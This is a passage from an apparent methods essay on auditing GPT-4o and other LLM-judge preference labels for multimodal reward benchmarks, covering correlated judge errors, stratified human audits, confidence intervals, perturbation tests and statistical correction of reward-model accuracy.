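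Even models from different companies also make many of the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of text answers. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

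One way to express this is the effective number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs, barely more than the judges' average of 92%. Three independent judges with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote did worse than the average judge, with 68% compared with 71%.

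A larger panel doesn't necessarily help. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, combined nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models judged how short texts relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another, and were scored against the majority verdict of 100 people. On the main dataset, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

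Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Identifying the best single model also requires comparing the models with human labels. Without those labels, a panel at least protects against choosing the worst judge. More elaborate voting improves the panel only slightly. Established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

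Mixing strong and weak judges works better than the weak judges' accuracy would suggest. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate on the same pairs, at 93.3%, but the mixed panel did best on the safety pairs, at 71.3%.

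Both studies used text. The errors of image or audio judges could be more or less correlated, and anyone building a panel would have to measure the correlation on pairs with human labels.

### Keeping only the pairs on which judges agree

Many teams use a panel to discard any pair on which the judges disagree, as Kong and colleagues did with Omni-Preference's two judges. This helps much less if the judges make the same errors.

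To see how much less, suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. They all give the same verdict on 56% of pairs and decide independently on the rest. This produces an error correlation of 0.56, the value Hossain and colleagues measured. The table gives percentages.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdicts that are right | 89.6 | 84.2 | 80.0 |
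| Pairs on which all three agree | 52.0 | 78.9 | 100.0 |
| Agreed verdicts that are right | 98.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 |

In the middle column, discarding the 21% of pairs with a dissenting vote raises label accuracy by only 1.2 points. Real judges share errors in more complicated ways, but Kohli's data also suggest that checking for disagreement leaves errors undetected. When all nine models gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time, while nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

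Filtering also changes what the benchmark measures. The pairs that remain are easier, so reward models get higher scores on them. The wrong labels that remain are mistakes that several leading models make, and a reward model built on a similar base model is likely to make them too.

Hu and colleagues filtered in the opposite direction for their picture tasks. They dropped the pairs on which nearly all verdicts agreed and had people label many of the others. This is a sensible use of expensive annotators, but if the nine judges confidently agreed on the wrong image, the researchers dropped the pair as easy before any person saw it. The benchmark therefore can't reveal mistakes that all nine judges share.

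### Guiding the judges with human labels

A more promising approach is to use human labels to steer the judges. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for text in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs, kept 26 million after checking and filtering, and trained a series of reward models on those.

The work began with a small set of pairs that people had checked carefully, using search engines for facts and running code where necessary. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human-checked pairs. Wherever it failed or was unsure, they looked for similar unchecked pairs. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct answer, they retrieved up to

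8 × (1 − p), rounded up,

similar pairs when it was right, and up to eight when it was wrong. A correct verdict with p = 0.7 thus led to three more pairs, and one with p = 0.95 to a single pair.

Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs. The prompt for each pair included similar examples with human labels. Each model voted several times, and the researchers combined the results across models. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs. They processed the remaining millions without people. To choose which labels to recheck, they used the best reward model from the earlier rounds and another trained only on human-checked data.

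Across seven text benchmarks, the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model, built on Qwen3, averaged 79.3%, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o as a judge. The 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 70.9%. These results are for the whole method, including a very large amount of data, so they don't show how much the human examples contributed.

The method addresses shared errors more directly than a vote does, because human labels can expose a mistake that every model makes. But this works only if the human-checked set contains that kind of case, and the automatic stage can repeat whatever the people missed. The method is also unproven for images and sound. An example of a description rejected for inventing a cat might lead a judge to check the next photograph more carefully, but examples can't help a judge that misreads the photograph or can't tell two voices apart.

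## What should be checked before the labels are relied on?

Before relying on GPT-4o's labels, developers should have several people label a sample of the pairs without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, then report how often the human labels agree with GPT-4o's on each kind of pair. A few hundred pairs are enough for a useful estimate of overall agreement, but not for precise estimates for every modality and task. Tests that alter GPT-4o's input can find some faults with hardly any human labels. Developers can also use the human labels to correct a reward model's measured accuracy.

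### State what the labels are for

How accurate the labels need to be depends on their use. A developer training a reward model mainly needs to rule out consistent mistakes, while one testing reward models needs most of the individual labels to be right.

It's best to set a pass mark before the audit, because afterwards it is tempting to accept any result. For example, the mark could require the labels to match human judgments on at least 80% of pairs in every group.

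Auditing the labels isn't enough, because accurate labels don't guarantee that a benchmark is useful. Ma, Gao and colleagues argue in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) that a benchmark should predict how well a reward model works in practice. They compared reward models' scores on their benchmark of text answers with how well the models performed when used to pick the best of several answers and to train another model.

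### Draw the sample in groups

A random sample of the whole dataset consists mainly of the most common kind of pair, which is often the easiest. The audit should therefore sample separately from each modality, task and band of score margins. With two modalities and three margin bands, sampling 100 pairs from each of the six groups would take 600 pairs. Splitting by task as well would multiply that number, so it makes sense to separate tasks only where GPT-4o's accuracy is likely to differ, such as between describing a photograph and solving a geometry problem.

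The overall agreement rate must then weight each group by its share of the dataset. Suppose 20% of the pairs in the dataset have small margins, but half of the audited pairs do. If GPT-4o agrees with people on 70% of the small-margin pairs and 94% of the others, the audit's raw average is 82%. The correct estimate for the dataset is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 94%, or about 89%.

The sample should include pairs that the pipeline discarded, along with their GPT-4o scores, to show whether filtering made the benchmark more accurate or just easier. If people see a clear winner in most of these pairs and GPT-4o scored that answer higher, the filter is removing good but difficult pairs. If GPT-4o usually scored the wrong answer higher, the filter is removing mislabeled pairs, as intended.

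Pairs that share a photograph or recording aren't independent, because a judge that misinterprets it may get all of them wrong. Drawing only one pair from each photograph or recording avoids this problem.

### Keep the annotators blind and use several per pair

Annotators need the original image or recording and both answers in random order. They shouldn't see GPT-4o's scores, its explanations or the names of the models that wrote the answers. They should also be able to answer "no clear difference", since a forced choice records ties as preferences.

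At least three people should label each pair independently. With only one, a disagreement with GPT-4o could be either side's mistake, and there is no way to measure how often people agree with each other, which is the benchmark for GPT-4o's agreement with them. Ma and colleagues had people check all 5,660 answers in their benchmark, which is far more thorough than most audits, but they divided the answers among five annotators. For fit with the user's wishes, chosen answers averaged at least 4.8 out of 5 and rejected answers averaged below 1.5. These averages don't show how often two annotators would have given the same score.

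Having another person label a pair costs as much as labeling a new pair. With money for 600 judgments, a team could have three people label 200 pairs or one person label 600. A reasonable compromise is to have three people label 100 pairs and one person label another 300. The 100 pairs measure the human ceiling, which is how often people agree with each other, and all 400 can be used to measure GPT-4o's agreement with people.

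### What a small audit can prove

Every agreement figure needs an interval, because another sample would have given a somewhat different result. The Wilson method works well for small samples and for percentages near 100. If a judge agrees with people on a share p of n pairs, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

In the PointRubric audit, the interval for 48 of 50 text pairs runs from 86.5% to 98.9%. The simpler textbook formula would give 96% plus or minus 5.4 points, which puts the upper limit above 100%. In the Omni-Preference audit, the interval for 85 of 100 audio pairs runs from about 77% to 91%.

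With a pass mark of 80%, the text audit therefore passes and the audio audit doesn't, although 85% is above the mark. An audit that finds 85% agreement needs about 250 pairs to show that true agreement is above 80%. The table shows how the interval narrows when the observed agreement is 80%.

| Pairs audited | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 67.0 to 88.8 |
| 100 | 71.1 to 86.7 |
| 200 | 73.9 to 85.0 |
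| 400 | 75.8 to 83.6 |
| 1,000 | 77.4 to 82.4 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many pairs. An audit of 400 pairs gives a fairly precise overall figure, but if the pairs are split evenly across ten tasks, each task has only 40 pairs and an interval more than 20 points wide.

Kappa should appear beside the percentage agreement for each group, with its own interval. If each answer wins about half the time, kappa for the audio audit would be about 0.70, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.81.

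### An audit by score gap

*A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template for an audio audit. The benchmark tests how well models describe a voice, for example as high-pitched, nasal and full of awe. Three open-weight judges, none of them GPT-4o, scored each description from 1 to 10 by comparing it with written information about the recording, without hearing the audio.

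The researchers selected 100 pairs of descriptions from 14 systems, with extra pairs where the judges' scores were close. For each pair, fifteen people heard the original recording and chose the better description, without seeing the written information. The researchers also used eight trials with known answers to check attention, and excluded two people who got fewer than six right. The other 13 labelled every pair, so every pair had a majority choice.

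The judges' average scores favoured the same description as the majority in 85 of 99 pairs (85.9%), with a kappa of 0.72. The only other pair had equal scores. The table groups the 99 pairs by the gap between the two scores, with Wilson intervals added.

| Score gap | Pairs | Agreement (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 15 | 73.3 | 48 to 89 |
| Small | 20 | 80.0 | 58 to 92 |
| Medium | 24 | 87.5 | 69 to 96 |
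| Large | 25 | 92.0 | 75 to 98 |
| Largest | 15 | 93.3 | 70 to 99 |

Agreement rises steadily with the score gap, which suggests that the size of the gap is worth keeping. Each row on its own is weak evidence, since the first and last rows differ by only three pairs. Other users can also adjust the overall figure using this breakdown. If half the pairs in a dataset had the smallest gaps, expected agreement would be about 81% instead of 86%.

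Using several judges mainly helped with ties. Averaged over three runs, Qwen3-32B agreed with the human majority on 83.1% of the pairs where its two scores differed, only slightly less than the panel. But it gave equal scores in 35 of the 100 pairs, so it agreed with the majority in only 54. An agreement figure that leaves out ties should come with the number of pairs it covers.

### The same agreement can mean different things

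Wang and colleagues audited single yes-or-no verdicts, which are closer to rubric criteria, for *UniGenBench*, their benchmark of image generators. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether a generated image meets specific requirements, such as a dumpling looking up in surprise. The researchers took 400 of these verdicts, 40 from each of ten categories, and had five people judge each case independently. Gemini matched the human majority 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66.

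That figure is close to the 86% for speaking styles, but the human ceilings differ widely. Two annotators agreed on 92% of the UniGenBench decisions, while two listeners agreed on only 67% of the speaking-style pairs.

These ceilings still aren't directly comparable with the judges' results, because a majority vote varies less than one person's label. A fairer comparison is how often a typical annotator agreed with the majority. The published figures imply a rate of about 95% for UniGenBench and at most 81% for speaking styles. So Gemini did much worse than a typical annotator on UniGenBench, while the speaking-style judges did about as well as a typical listener or slightly better.

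The ceiling also helps explain differences between categories. Gemini scored only 79% on both logical reasoning and combining several concepts in one image. But annotators agreed with each other on 85% of the reasoning decisions and 88% of the concept-combination decisions, so the task itself accounts for more of the difficulty with reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that the results support using Gemini as the evaluator. That may be fair for comparing generators, but one wrong verdict in six is a lot for labels used individually.

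### Tests that need few human labels

An audit shows how often the labels are wrong but not always why. To find out why, developers can change one part of the judge's input and check whether the label changes as it should. These tests are cheap enough to run on thousands of pairs. They require the original judge, so teams that used GPT-4o have to run them before OpenAI shuts it down.

| Change | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
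|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the answers or of the rubric's score descriptions | Same label | Position bias |
| Repeat the request unchanged | Same label | Random variation |
| Remove the image or recording | Tie or uncertainty if the answers differ only in what it contains | Guessing from the text |
| Replace it with one that makes the other answer right | Opposite label | Image or sound not used |
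| Change one fact in a correct answer | Lower score | Errors overlooked |
| Repeat a point in other words | No higher score | Length bias |

Removing the image is most useful on pairs of answers that differ in one visual detail, because a judge can often reject a vague answer without seeing the picture. In the bicycle example, a judge that still prefers one description with the photograph removed must be relying on something else, such as completeness.

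Replacing the image is a stronger test. Developers could edit the photograph to show a cat asleep on the saddle. The description with the cat would then be accurate and more complete, so the label should flip. For sound, developers could record the same words in two different tones, as Miller and colleagues did.

To test whether GPT-4o notices errors, evaluators can take 200 photo descriptions that people have confirmed are correct and change one detail in each, such as a colour or a number. This is easier than editing the photographs. If GPT-4o scores the altered description at least as high as the original in 60 cases, it misses about 30% of such errors (95% confidence interval 24% to 37%). A model can make the edits, but a person should check a sample, because an edited detail can happen to be true.

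Chandra and colleagues ran a text version of this test on one of their judges, Qwen3-32B. They had another model write five kinds of bad description: those that contradicted the recording's basic facts, only repeated the instruction, were long and elegant but empty, put false claims in cautious language ("may suggest"), or described a different speaker. The judge scored all five kinds clearly lower for accuracy than the correct descriptions. Cautiously worded falsehoods scored almost 7.5 points lower on the 10-point scale.

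However, on a separate scale meant for invented content, the judge didn't consistently rate those cautious falsehoods as severe. A criterion can therefore fail to measure what it is named for, which is a reason to test each criterion separately. The judge also had the true facts in writing, so the results don't show that a judge could detect the same errors by listening.

A second judge from another developer can help choose pairs for people to check. Pairs on which the judges disagree are likely to include many errors, so the audit should sample them more heavily. It should still include pairs on which the judges agree, because leading models make many of the same mistakes.

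### Could GPT-4o replace one of the annotators?

The alternative annotator test gives a yes-or-no answer to whether GPT-4o is good enough to stand in for a person, which an agreement figure alone doesn't show. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for at least three annotators and recommend 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether GPT-4o or that annotator is closer to the others. Suppose Ann and Ben prefer answer A, Cara prefers B, and GPT-4o rates A higher. With Cara left out, GPT-4o matches both remaining annotators and Cara matches neither, so GPT-4o is closer. With Ann left out, GPT-4o and Ann both match Ben but not Cara, and the test counts the tie in favour of both.

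Over 100 pairs, GPT-4o might do at least as well as Ann on 85, and Ann at least as well as GPT-4o on 90. Ann is then ahead by 5 points. Because GPT-4o is much cheaper, the test gives it an allowance, which Calderon and colleagues set at 10 points against crowd workers, 15 against skilled annotators and 20 against experts. GPT-4o beats Ann if her lead is significantly smaller than the allowance. In this example, the test statistic is

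t = (0.05 − allowance) / 0.05

With an allowance of 15 points, t is −2. A value this low would occur only about 2% of the time if Ann's true lead were 15 points. With an allowance of 10 points, t is −1, which is not significant. The same votes can lead to opposite conclusions, so the allowance should be fixed in advance. The procedure repeats the comparison for Ben and Cara, corrects for running several tests, and accepts GPT-4o if it beats at least half of the annotators.

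With a plain prompt, GPT-4o passed on six of eight text datasets and failed on both image datasets. In one image dataset, skilled annotators rated features of skin lesions, and the other involved describing abstract shapes. GPT-4o-mini passed on the lesion dataset. All six models failed on MT-Bench, the task most like labelling preference pairs, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. But each expert had labelled only about 80 items, so a judge would have had to do very well to pass.

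Often, no group of annotators has labelled every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for such data. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and measures the change in agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for missing labels. The model passes if replacing a human label increases disagreement by significantly less than 10%. If people's alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed group's alpha must be reliably above 0.56. About 100 items are often enough.

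CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known labels, can be used to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate on it as the average human annotator. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test does not show that the labels are good when people hardly agree with one another. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, because in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1. People's alpha was only 0.01 and 0.05 in their two speech datasets, and 0.12 in the two datasets of preferences between generated images. Chandra's listeners reached 0.35, so preferences about sound can be consistent enough to test. The study covered 18 newer or open models but not GPT-4o.

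Passing either test shows only that a judge can replace one annotator, but a good benchmark uses the majority vote of several. If three annotators are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A judge as accurate as one of them would be wrong more than twice as often as that majority. The judge may also share a bias with the annotators, and comparing its labels with theirs can't reveal it.

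### Correcting a reward model's accuracy

A team can use human labels to correct results based on GPT-4o's labels instead of deciding whether to accept those labels. Calderon and colleagues mention several methods for this, including prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. This method adjusts an estimate from many machine labels by the error measured on a smaller human-labelled sample.

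Suppose a reward model agrees with GPT-4o on 78% of 2,000 pairs. People then label another 300 pairs drawn at random from the same source, and GPT-4o labels those too. On the 300 pairs, the reward model agrees with GPT-4o 77% of the time and with people 70% of the time. GPT-4o's labels therefore make the reward model look 7 points too good:

corrected accuracy = 78% + (70% − 77%) = 71%

This works even if the reward model shares GPT-4o's mistakes, because the correction is based on the reward model's own results. Each reward model needs its own correction, but the same 300 human labels can be used for all of them. In the earlier example, where model X scored 68% and model Y 97%, the method would on average add 17 points to X and subtract 17 from Y, correctly ranking X above Y.

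The uncertainty comes from both samples. The 2,000 pairs give a slightly uncertain estimate of agreement with GPT-4o, and the 300 pairs give a much less certain estimate of the correction. If d is the share of pairs on which GPT-4o and people disagree, the standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 2,000 + (d − 0.07²) / 300)

The value of d matters because the correction depends only on the pairs where GPT-4o and people choose different answers. The reward model agrees with exactly one of them on those pairs, whereas on all other pairs it agrees with both or neither.

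The table shows how precise the corrected estimate is and how many human labels alone would give the same precision. The 300 human labels alone would give an estimate of 70%, plus or minus 5.2 points.

| GPT-4o's agreement with people (%) | 95% margin of the corrected estimate (points) | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | ±3.4 | 690 |
| 90 | ±3.9 | 520 |
| 83 | ±4.9 | 330 |
| 75 | ±5.9 | 230 |

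When GPT-4o agrees with human labels 83% of the time, its 2,000 labels improve precision only about as much as 30 more human labels would, and the corrected accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 76%. Below about 81% agreement, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the human labels alone. More GPT-4o labels would barely help, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of error of 4.6 points at 83% agreement.

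A refinement gives GPT-4o's labels less weight when they are less reliable:

corrected accuracy = 70% + w × (78% − 77%)

A weight w of 1 gives the original estimate of 71%, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. When GPT-4o agrees with people on 83% of pairs, the best weight is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 70.5% with a margin of error of 4.4 points. About 420 human labels alone would give the same margin. The saving is worthwhile but much smaller than one might expect from the low price of GPT-4o's labels. It would be larger on easy pairs, where GPT-4o agrees with people more often.

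All these figures assume that the audited pairs are a random sample. If the audit has a larger share of hard pairs than the full dataset, the team has to weight the groups before calculating the correction. The method also treats the human majority as correct, so it can't remove the majority's mistakes.

### What the documentation should record

The documentation should first state the intended use and describe the labels accordingly. If the dataset is meant for comparing cheap judges with GPT-4o, the documentation can call the labels an operational reference, as Xie and colleagues do. If it presents the labels as measures of answer quality, it should give evidence from human judgments to support that. If people made some labels and GPT-4o made others, the dataset should include the source of each label.

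The documentation for the labels should include the exact model snapshot, the dates of the requests, the full prompt, the rubric and its weights, the sampling settings, the number of runs and the rule for ties. Chandra and colleagues release their prompts, their decoding settings and the names of their judges.

The documentation must specify whether the judge received the original image or a reduced copy, and whether it received the audio recording, a transcript or a written description of the voice. Without this, a reader can't tell whether an audio label depends on anything audible. The documentation should also name the models that wrote the answers, so that others can check for self-preference.

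The dataset should include GPT-4o's verdict on each criterion as well as the winning answer, so that others can try different weights or remove pairs with small margins. Discarded pairs should go in a separate file, with the reason for each removal.

For the human audit, the dataset should include every annotator's vote, the instructions and the way the pairs were selected. It should also report counts rather than rounded percentages, so that readers can check them. Wang and colleagues, for example, report accuracies of 79%, 81% and 84% for categories with 40 decisions each. A single verdict on each decision can't produce those figures, because 31, 32, 33 and 34 correct answers out of 40 give 77.5%, 80%, 82.5% and 85%. There may be a harmless explanation, such as averaging over several runs, but readers can't tell from the published table.
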